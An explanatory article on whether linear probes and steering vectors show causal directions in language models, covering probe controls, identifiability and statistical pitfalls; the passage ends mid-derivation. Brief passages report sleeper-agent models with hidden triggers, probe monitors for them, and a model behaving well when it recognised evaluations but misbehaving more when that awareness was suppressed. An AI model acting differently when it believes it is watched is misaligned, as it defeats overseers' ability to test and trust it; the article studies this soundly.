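# Does a Successful Probe Show That a Direction Is Causal? The Identifiability and Testing of Probes and Steering Vectors

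## What a probe shows and what a causal claim adds

A large language model processes text in layers. At each layer, the model computes a long vector of numbers for each token (a word or a piece of one). This vector is called the hidden state, $h$, and later layers take it as input. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of such models, often look for a direction in the space of hidden states that tracks a concept. For example, the states for glowing film reviews might lie toward one end of the direction and the states for scathing reviews toward the other. Such directions are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to say what they show about the model, because a direction can track a concept almost perfectly even when nothing in the model's computation depends on it.

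The usual tool for finding a direction is a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes the set-up with two functions. The original model $f$ maps an input to an output and produces hidden states on the way. The probe $g$ is a separate classifier that maps a hidden state to some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher trains $f$ first, freezes it, and then trains $g$ on hidden states with labels attached. Most probes are linear. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

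$$\hat z = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $w$ is a learned vector, $b$ a learned offset, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe's direction is $w$. If the probe predicts the property on new examples better than chance, the property is decodable.

A cheaper recipe needs no training at all. Average the hidden states of examples that have the concept, average those of examples that lack it, and subtract:

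$$v = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no concept}].$$

This is the mean difference. It can serve as a probe (project a new hidden state onto $v$ and see whether the score is high) and also as a steering vector, which means that someone adds it to the hidden state while the model runs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write steering as

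$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. They also give the formula for ablation, which deletes whatever part of the hidden state lies along a direction and then lets the rest of the model run:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

An interchange intervention, the main tool of Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, involves two inputs. The experimenter runs the model on a source input, saves the hidden state at some site, runs the model on a base input, and puts the saved state in place of the one that the model computed there. It is also possible to exchange only the part along one direction:

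$$\tilde h_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} + \frac{w^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

Steering can push the hidden state to values it never takes without intervention. The exchange uses a value along $w$ from a real run, but combining that value with the rest of the base state may still produce such a state.

### Four claims about a direction

Someone who announces "the sentiment direction" of a model could mean any of the following.

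1. Decodability: a probe can predict the concept from the hidden state.
2. Effect: changing the hidden state along the direction changes the output.
3. Use: when nobody interferes, the model's output depends on the concept by way of this direction.
4. Uniqueness: no other direction does the same.

None of these follows from the one above it, and a network small enough to check by hand makes the first gap plain. Geiger and colleagues construct it in an appendix. It takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and returns their sum. Its hidden layer has three units:

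$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k.$$

The output weights are $(0, 1, 0)$, so the output equals $h_2$ and does not depend on the other two units. For the input $(2, 3, 4)$, the hidden state is $(5, 9, 4)$ and the output is 9.

A probe for $i + j$ hardly needs training here. Read $h_1$, and the answer is right on every one of the thousand possible inputs. Now set $h_1$ to 100 and let the network finish. The output is still 9. Setting $h_3$ to 100 gives 9 as well, whereas setting $h_2$ to 100 gives 100. So the sum $i + j$ is perfectly decodable along the $h_1$ direction, and changing the hidden state along that direction has no effect whatever. (The direction lies in the network's null space, which comes up again under steering.)

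Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge how two sentences relate logically, using sentences with many quantifiers and negations. It got 88.5% right on the test set. They then trained probes to read one intermediate quantity, the logical relation between the object noun phrases of the two sentences, leaving out quantifiers such as "every" or "no" ("odd idea" against "idea", for instance). The probes succeeded at nearly every site the team tried. The team also ran interchange interventions, which replace the hidden state at a site with the one from another sentence pair. At only a small number of sites, the swap changed the verdict in the way that it should if the site carried that relation. The team swapped whole vectors and not single directions, and even at the best site the predicted pattern held on only a subset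 of the examples. A swap can also fail at a site whose information does matter, if the model keeps a second copy somewhere else.

Steering along a direction can change a network's output even if the network never uses that direction. For example, suppose we add a unit $h_4$ to the toy network that is zero on every input and feeds the output with weight 1. Setting $h_4$ to 50 changes the answer from 9 to 59, although $h_4$ plays no part in how the network normally adds. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. They treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but warn that the intervention may work through pathways that have little to do with the normal mechanism.

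For some years, most work on probes neglected a question that Belinkov states directly: "Does model *f* use the information discovered by probe *g*?" Studies that tested it reached different conclusions. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a language model's hidden states using the gradients of a probe for subject-verb agreement, and the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. They concluded that probes can find features that the model uses. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed what their probes had found, and saw that removing a highly decodable property could do little damage to the model's predictions. They concluded that probes do not always find features that the model uses. The two conclusions are compatible. Models use some decodable properties but not others, and a probe's accuracy does not reveal which ones they use.

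### The causal ladder, with sentiment as the example

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that interpretability researchers use the vocabulary of causal inference to distinguish such claims. They start from computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

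Their example of association is a linear probe that reads sentiment from layer 12 of a model with 92% accuracy on held-out text. The researcher has only recorded hidden states and fitted a classifier to them. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or even that the model represents sentiment there, since the probe would be just as accurate if some other concept in the earlier layers drove both the hidden state at layer 12 and the model's output.

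On the next rung, the experimenter changes the hidden state. In Pearl's notation, the experimenter compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, the distribution of outputs when the hidden state is set to $\tilde h$, with the ordinary $p(y)$. For sentiment, the experimenter might add the probe's direction at layer 12 while the model continues a lukewarm review, and count how often the continuation turns favourable. If the count rises, adding the direction changes the tone on prompts like these. The experiment doesn't show whether the model handles sentiment that way without the intervention, or what happens on other prompts.

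A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened. For example, if the model read a particular review and called it negative, would it have called that same review positive had its hidden state been different along the direction? Pearl's procedure for answering such a question has three steps: infer the background factors that produced the observed run, make the change, and recompute with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping hidden states performs only the second step, so most of what interpretability researchers call counterfactual evidence is actually interventional.

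Taken literally, that seems too strict for a neural network. As Geiger and colleagues point out, networks are closed systems in which an experimenter can observe and manipulate everything. Anyone can rerun the same prompt with one number changed and look at the result. For example, "Had $h_1$ been 100, the output for $(2, 3, 4)$ would still have been 9" is a true counterfactual. The difficulty returns when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as what the model would have answered if *the sentiment* had been positive and all else the same. To compute that, the researcher needs to know which edit of the hidden state changes the sentiment and nothing else, but a researcher with a candidate direction does not yet know this.

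A claim is easier to check when it specifies an estimand and, if it is causal, an intervention class. An estimand is the precise quantity that researchers want to estimate. The accuracy of the best linear probe at layer 12 is one estimand, and the average change in the probability of a favourable continuation per unit of steering strength is another. The second also requires an intervention class, which is the set of manipulations over which the claim is supposed to hold, such as adding multiples of $v$ at layer 12, ablating $w$ there, or exchanging the component along $w$ between pairs of reviews. Two groups that report a sentiment direction can appear to contradict each other when they have only measured different estimands under different interventions.

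Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study on 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung that the wording suggests. In roughly half of the cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. This figure is rough because language models did the rating, with people checking part of the work, and the papers were not chosen systematically. It also depends heavily on how much causal meaning one reads into verbs like "encodes", which many people in the field use out of habit. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the gap more to young terminology than to bad findings.

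### When the evidence fits many directions

Even evidence from the right rung may fit more than one answer. The three-unit network shows how badly this can go for a probe. Every hidden state that it produces satisfies $h_2 = h_1 + h_3$, so $i + j$ is available from $h_1$ and equally from $h_2 - h_3$. In fact, any probe with weights

$$w_t = (1 - t,\; t,\; -t)$$

reads $i + j$ without a single error, whatever number one picks for $t$. More data will not help, because no input ever produces a hidden state on which these probes differ.

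The directions $w_0$, $w_1$, and $w_{-3}$ are all perfect probes for the same quantity, but steering with them has different effects. Adding $w_t$ to the hidden state changes the output by exactly $t$. For the input $(2, 3, 4)$, steering with $w_0$ leaves the output at 9, $w_1$ raises it to 10, and $w_{-3}$ lowers it to 6.

The probes $w_t$ form an equivalence class, a set of candidates that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable, up to such a class, when it has the same value for every member of the class and different values for different classes. We can then determine the class from the estimand's value, but not the member. In the toy network, the probe's reading on ordinary inputs is identifiable from probing data because it equals $i + j$ for every $t$, but the effect of steering along the probe is not, because it equals $t$,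 which could have any value.

A single steering experiment would determine $t$. In general, which candidates remain in the class depends on what the experimenter can do. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. The data can impose the same sort of limit as the tools. If every positive review in a dataset is about comedies and every negative one is about horror films, neither a probe trained on it nor a mean difference can separate sentiment from topic. Separating them requires finding or writing reviews that break this pattern, such as positive reviews of horror films.

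The $w_t$ example also shows why we should not quickly conclude from a steering effect that the network uses the quantity the probe reads. Steering with $w_1$ turns $(5, 9, 4)$ into $(5, 10, 3)$, which raises the probe's reading, $h_2 - h_3$, from 5 to 7 and the output from 9 to 10. Raising $i + j$ by two with $k$ unchanged would have raised the output to 11, so the steering is not equivalent to changing $i + j$. It changes the output only through its component on $h_2$, where the network stores the sum of all three digits.

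### Which claim a given job needs

Not every job needs all four claims. A monitor, which is a classifier that watches a deployed model and raises an alarm, needs only decodability, provided that it holds up on the inputs the monitor will meet. Barez and colleagues give the example of the probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a hidden trigger appears. The direction was the mean difference between the hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, but a random triggered input still scored above a random normal one more than 99% of the time (an AUROC above 99%). MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the two groups of hidden states lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. For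 a monitor, it doesn't matter that the result fails to show that the direction is unique or that the model uses it.

A monitor cannot show that a model is safe. Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to judge a model's safety from probe results, or to conclude that a concept is absent because a probe failed to find it. The information might be present in a form that the probe could not detect.

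Steering a model along a direction can make it refuse dangerous requests more often, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. For someone who only wants to control the model, this is enough as long as the side effects are tolerable. Explaining a refusal also requires evidence that the model uses the direction when it isn't being steered. "The model refused because it recognised the request as harmful, and here is the direction that carried the recognition" is a claim about an ordinary run, and neither a good probe nor a strong steering vector is enough to support it. Calling the direction "the refusal direction", if meant literally, further claims that it is the only one.

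Joshi and colleagues make a related proposal in terms of equivalence classes. For a two-way classifier, recovering the hidden variables up to an affine map (an invertible linear mixing plus a shift) should be enough, because groups that a flat boundary can separate before the map can still be separated by one afterwards. Steering may need only blockwise recovery, which identifies the subspace that holds a concept but not the individual axes inside it. Editing a single piece of knowledge needs elementwise recovery, which identifies each variable separately. This ordering is sensible but so far conjectural, and they leave open which class is the weakest that suffices in practice.

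### The pragmatic objection

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the case that, if control needs only an effect, people who want control need not worry too much about identifiability. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team has given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. They advise others to pick a proxy task, an objective test that tracks the real goal, and then use the simplest method that does well on it. A companion post from Google DeepMind states that significant impact does not require near-complete understanding.

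Their leading example is a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted the vector, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did not have to prove that the vector was unique. Sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate method for splitting hidden states into interpretable parts, did not outperform the vector.

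Joshi and colleagues do not dispute these successes, and they allow that such evidence may be enough for exploration. But they argue that a success carries over to new conditions only if the test has ruled out other internal explanations that could produce the same result but would fail later. They point to edits of a model's knowledge that fail when someone paraphrases the question, steering vectors that are miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes that break when the data change. They think practitioners can use identifiability theory to work out which assumption to check beforehand and which failure to expect if it is false. The toy network illustrates this, since we can predict from the algebra that someone who picked $w_0$ for its perfect accuracy and then tried to steer with it would see no effect.

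The prediction is still mostly untested on real models. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested prospectively whether their framework forecasts failures. The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Nanda and colleagues warn that using a proxy can lead to overfitting. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would score very well on the benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend repeatedly trying to disprove one's own result and testing it on a different distribution. This amounts to searching for members of the equivalence class that pass the first test and fail the second, though they don't use that term.

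The two differ in how much one must know before relying on a result, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows. For control, the intervention only had to change the model's behaviour, and it did. But its purpose was to learn how the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested, and the 8% figure measures that only if subtracting the vector weakened the model's recognition of tests and left the rest of its conduct alone. If the vector also carried some general caution, subtracting it would have caused part of the misbehaviour counted in the 8%.

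## Checking whether the probe has found the concept at all

The test-awareness vector might carry something besides awareness of tests. Probes have a similar problem at an earlier stage, because a probe can score very well for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after. These reasons differ a lot, so each needs its own check, and a probe that passes one check can still fail another.

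### A probe that works out the answer by itself

Suppose we probe the hidden layer of the three-unit network for the parity of $i + j$, that is, whether the sum is even or odd. A large enough neural network, trained as a probe, will get every input right, because it only has to learn which of the nineteen possible values of $h_1$ are even. A linear probe can get at most 55% right, compared with 50% for guessing, because even and odd values alternate along the $h_1$ direction and a linear probe can only cut the space in two. The large probe computes parity itself from $i + j$, since nothing in the three-unit network does.

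Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do on its own. They trained probes to read parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also made up a control task. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Knowledge of grammar is useless here. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its arbitrary tag. They then define

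$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Their linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity is $97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0$. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of $97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5$. The larger probe is 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it learns random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's hidden states are organised by part of speech. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same type of probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

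Shrinking the probe makes it more selective. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the tagging probe's accuracy stayed at 97.2% on the real task but fell to 80.6% on the control. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity and sometimes lowered it.

The control task has to match the suspected shortcut, which for tagging is usually memorising words but differs for other probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Hidden states from early in the reasoning work more often than those from late in it, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. The paper therefore trains control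 probes on success labels shuffled among hidden states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful signal to learn. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes in the main comparison.

Two papers criticise selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that gets its labels by prompting the language model. It reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to an assumption behind control tasks, that hidden states cannot contain random labels. In a sense they can, because the random tag depends only on the word, and the word can usually be recovered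 from the hidden state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) adds that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

These objections seem right, so low selectivity shows only that the probe *could* have reached its score by memorising words. One can find out whether it did by testing it on words that never occurred in its training data, where memorisation doesn't help.

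### Counting the effort

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe sizes that gave good selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid the search by measuring how hard the probe has to work for its score. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In one version of the method, Alice sends the labels of a small first block uncompressed. Both of them then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses its predictions to compress the labels of the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on to the end of the data. The total length is

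$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{(h,\,y)\,\in\,\text{block } s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y \mid h)},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ the number of examples in the first block, $S$ the number of blocks, and $q_{s-1}$ the probe trained on all the blocks before block $s$. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label to which it gives 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A probe that catches on after a few examples therefore yields a short code. One that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs yields a long code, even if it ends up just as accurate.

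Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with a two-hidden-layer probe. At ELMo's embedding layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. Judged by accuracy, this layer would seem to represent the random tags better. But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. One layer up, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. Voita and Titov also tried ten different probe settings at the embedding layer. Accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight of them, while description length gave the right ranking in all ten.

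They also have a second version, which charges explicitly for the probe's weights:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\Big[\sum_{(h,\,y)} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_w(y \mid h)}\Big]}_{\text{labels}}.$$

Here $q_w$ is the probe with weights $w$, $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the KL term is the number of bits needed to describe the change from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. The two versions gave largely the same results, although one penalises large probes and the other penalises probes that need a lot of data.

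### The same probe on an untrained network

Another baseline keeps the labels and randomises the network instead, which can reveal a problem that a control task can miss. If the three-unit network is given random weights, a linear probe will still read $i + j$ perfectly, because three digits can almost always be recovered from three random mixtures of them. So $i + j$ is decodable in the original network because it was in the input and the hidden layer preserved it, not because of how the network adds.

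A probe can tag words almost as accurately from an untrained network as from ELMo. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 96.3% of words correctly from an untrained network, 97.2% from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6, 26.0 and 31.4 respectively, probably because a probe can easily read word identity from the untrained network and use it to tag, while ELMo's second layer makes words harder to recognise but gives nearly the same tagging accuracy. On a larger tagging dataset, Voita and Titov found accuracies of 95.7% for an untrained network and 97.8% for ELMo's first layer, with code lengths of 294 and 192 kilobits.

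Both experiments kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so they measure what training those layers adds but provide little evidence about what training as a whole adds.

### How large a probe to use

Much of the argument about control tasks comes from a disagreement about what a probe is for. Pimentel and colleagues take the common phrase "how much information the representation contains" literally. The mutual information $I(T; S)$ between a property $T$ and a sentence $S$ is the number of bits by which knowing the sentence reduces uncertainty about the property. Since the model computes its hidden states from the sentence and nothing else,

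$$I(T; h(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

Processing can't create information, though it can lose some. The three-unit network loses some because it maps both $(2, 3, 4)$ and $(3, 2, 4)$ to the hidden state $(5, 9, 4)$, so no probe of any size can tell whether the 2 or the 3 came first. A language model hardly ever maps two different sentences to exactly the same numbers. If it never does, the two sides of the inequality are equal, and BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does.

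For the choice of probe, they use the bound

$$I(T; h) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid h),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before seeing anything and $H_q(T \mid h)$ is the probe's cross-entropy, its average surprise at the right answer. The better the probe, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. So they recommend always using the best-performing probe, however complex. They regard the question whether the hidden state encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task as a false dichotomy.

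Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, on this view, a perfect probe would teach us about the language and nothing about the model. By this standard the parity of $i + j$ is fully present in the three-unit network. In eleven languages, they also compared BERT's hidden states with a simple baseline, fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. BERT's states gave more information about parts of speech in only five languages. For English the gain was 0.16 bits, out of 3.61 bits of total uncertainty. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in every language but never much above 12%. Several of the estimated gains for parts of speech were negative, which is impossible in theory, so the estimation errors must be about as large as many of the gains.

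The right probe capacity therefore depends on the claim. Someone arguing that a layer has lost a property should try the strongest probe available, since a weak one may have missed it. Someone claiming a *direction* needs a linear probe, because the claim is that a weighted sum of the hidden state can read off the property, and a nonlinear probe doesn't provide a single direction. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and suggest that researchers study it instead of the amount of information. Description length is one attempt to measure it. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends treating accuracy and complexity as two separate goals, arguing that researchers can easily game either one if they ignore the other.

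### A probe that reads a neighbouring feature

None of the checks so far will notice if the probe has found a real, simple and easily extracted feature that happens to be the wrong one. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, demonstrate this with networks that had no reason to encode the concept. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". They trained the network only on examples without negation words. Then they trained a probe for negation on its hidden states, using datasets in which the two labels agreed to different degrees. They measure the agreement by

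$$\kappa = \Pr(\text{task label} = \text{concept label}),$$

so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means that the labels always coincide.

At $\kappa = 0.5$, the probe was right about half the time, as expected if the concept is absent. Its accuracy rose with $\kappa$ because it was using features for contradiction, which predict negation when the two are correlated in the data. The same happened with artificial sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. Part of the evidence that the concept was absent is the probe's failure at $\kappa = 0.5$, and a failed probe doesn't prove absence. But even if the concept was present, the rise in accuracy can't have come from anything new in the network, which was frozen while the correlation in the probe's data changed.

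Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own feature is present and sufficient. Max-margin classifiers choose the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples, and ordinary logistic probes approach the same solution on separable data if trained for long enough. For example, let the first of two coordinates be the concept's feature and the second a correlated one, with positive examples at $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ and negative examples at $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The first coordinate alone classifies everything correctly, with the nearest examples at distance 1 from the boundary. The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ also classifies everything correctly, but its nearest examples are at distance $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A max-margin probe therefore gives both features equal weight, even though the correlation fails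 in half of the examples, and it misclassifies a new positive example at $(1, -2)$.

Overall accuracy hides this. Kumar and colleagues therefore look only at the minority group, the examples in which the correlation breaks. If $\text{Acc}^f$ is the probe's accuracy there and $\text{Acc}^*$ is that of a clean probe, the spuriousness score is

$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}^f(\text{minority})}{\text{Acc}^*(\text{minority})} \right|.$$

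The clean probe is trained on examples that all have the same value of the correlated feature. For sentiment, these could all be reviews of comedies. If the clean probe classifies 90% of scathing reviews of comedies and glowing reviews of horror films correctly and the original probe classifies 60% correctly, the score is $|1 - 60/90| = 0.33$. In their experiments, the probes' scores rose with $\kappa$. The method is limited to correlated features that someone has already thought of and has labels for.

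Truth probes show how easy it is to overlook a confound. Several groups had trained probes to tell from a language model's hidden states whether a statement is true. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes of this kind on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and found that probes trained on plain statements generalised poorly to them. A probe that detects truth should also work on negated statements, so this failure suggests that the probes had learned something else.

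In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied that the fault lay in the training data and the choice of direction. Write $\tau = 1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p = 1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. They model the hidden state as roughly

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $t_G$ a general truth direction, and $t_P$ a direction whose meaning flips under negation. From affirmative statements alone, the mean difference is $2(t_G + t_P)$. Projecting negated statements onto $t_G + t_P$ gives, apart from a constant, $\tau(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2)$. If $t_P$ is the longer of the two, the probe calls true negated statements false and false ones true. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the $t_P$ terms cancel and the mean difference is $2t_G$, which works for both kinds as long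 as $t_P$ has little overlap with it. This is a real repair. It also came after somebody had thought of testing negation, and nothing in the algebra rules out a further term for some construction that nobody has tried.

### Decodable although the task never needed it

A probe may find exactly the right feature even though the network does not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data chosen so that they could be fairly sure a given property was useless for the task. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help tell the answers apart. This left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample of the full data. They did the same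 for whether the subject and the object are singular or plural. They then trained probes for each property on data where it did vary, and made sure that the words that reveal the property did not appear in both the probe's training and test sets.

The table gives the accuracy of the probes, in percent, for the network that averages over all word positions. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary data | Trained with the property held constant |
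|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | 76.11 | 75.48 |

So the probes do almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped with the task. An automatic parser sorted the sentences, and its labels matched the established ones only 88 to 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. These misplaced sentences seem unlikely to explain differences of well under a point.

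Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the averaging network fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. Even then, holding tense constant made little difference (63.07% against 63.75%), and both figures were still above chance.

They also built an artificial task in which a network had to classify whether two strings begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings as noise. Probes could still detect the inserted letter from the network's hidden state well above chance, though less well when the network had fewer hidden units. This suggests that networks with spare capacity retain some information the task doesn't require.

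The networks in these experiments are small and old, and Ravichander and colleagues tested no transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Almost any property of a text also helps a general-purpose language model predict the next word somewhere, so one can rarely say that its training never needed a property such as tense. The result matters more for narrower claims, for example that the model relies on tense when it answers a certain kind of question. Improving the probe will not settle such a claim, because the probe in this experiment already detected correctly what the hidden state contained.

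### The best of a thousand probes

Researchers usually train a probe for every layer, and often for every attention head, a small unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If none carries the concept and each probe has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about 51 probes will look significant, and the best of them may look impressive.

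A permutation test handles this if it repeats the whole search. Shuffle the labels, retrain all 1,024 probes, and keep only the highest score. Call it $M^{(b)}$, and do this $B$ times. Then compare the best score on the real labels, $M_{\text{obs}}$, with these maxima:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M^{(b)} \ge M_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If two of 99 shuffled searches do as well as the real one, $\hat p = 3/100$. Taking the maximum accounts for both the number of probes and the similarity of results from neighbouring layers. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 1,024, so a permutation test for a single head could pass only with more than 20,000 shuffles. With either method, the winning probe's accuracy is still inflated because the probe was chosen for its high accuracy, so a fair estimate requires fresh data.

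*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper deliberately repeats this mistake with a BERT whose weights are all random. Across layers and components of its hidden states, a number of correlations with the sentiment of film reviews have p-values below the usual 5% threshold.

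The paper treats that case as the easy one because a correction for multiple tests removes it. A correction doesn't help when a random network really does make the concept decodable. To test for this, the researchers use the same formula for $\hat p$, but instead of shuffling labels, they reinitialise the network $B$ times and train the probe on each random version. When they tested for sentiment in 1,000 film reviews with $B = 100$, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. This is probably because even a random network gives "awful" a different vector from "superb", so a probe can learn which words are positive.

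This result doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment, because the test had limited data and averaged the hidden states over each text, and the trained network's advantage did grow towards the later layers. The trained networks did better in the paper's other two experiments. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers beat the random versions, though by a much smaller margin than they beat guessing. The last experiment used a linear probe to read the locations of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. So training did add information about location, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited the layers with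 much that was already in the word vectors.

### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a linear probe for sentiment passes all of these tests. It works on words it has not seen, and does clearly better than the same probe on a randomised network. It correctly classifies positive reviews of horror films and negative reviews of comedies, and the result at the chosen layer replicates on fresh data after correcting for the search over layers. Then sentiment is linearly decodable from that layer for reviews like those in the test, and the trained layers make it easier to decode than random layers would.

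Decodability is the first of the four claims one can make about a direction. The letter "c" was also decodable in networks whose task didn't require it. None of these checks could distinguish among the three-unit network's probes $w_t$.

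## Why the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for changing it

A researcher whose probe has passed all these checks may want to steer with it. The simplest way is to add the probe's weights $w$ to the hidden state $h$, which is possible because the two have the same number of entries. But the weights are a rule for scoring a state with the single number $w^\top h$, whereas a steering vector $v$ specifies how far to move each unit.

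A change of units affects the two directions differently. Suppose we record $h_1$ of the three-unit network in tenths, so that 5 becomes 50. A displacement that raised $h_1$ by 1 must now raise it by 10, while a probe that gave $h_1$ a weight of 1 must now give it 0.1 to produce the same score. The network hasn't changed, but a vector that served both purposes before can no longer do so.

### Two directions from the same averages

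Write $\Delta\mu$ for the mean difference and $\Sigma$ for the within-class covariance, the matrix that records how much each unit varies among examples of the same class and which units vary together. A good probe gives the two classes very different average scores and gives examples of the same class similar scores. Fisher's criterion combines the two aims:

$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}.$$

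The numerator is the squared gap between the average scores, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(w^\top \Sigma\, w)\,\Delta\mu = (w^\top \Delta\mu)\,\Sigma\, w.$$

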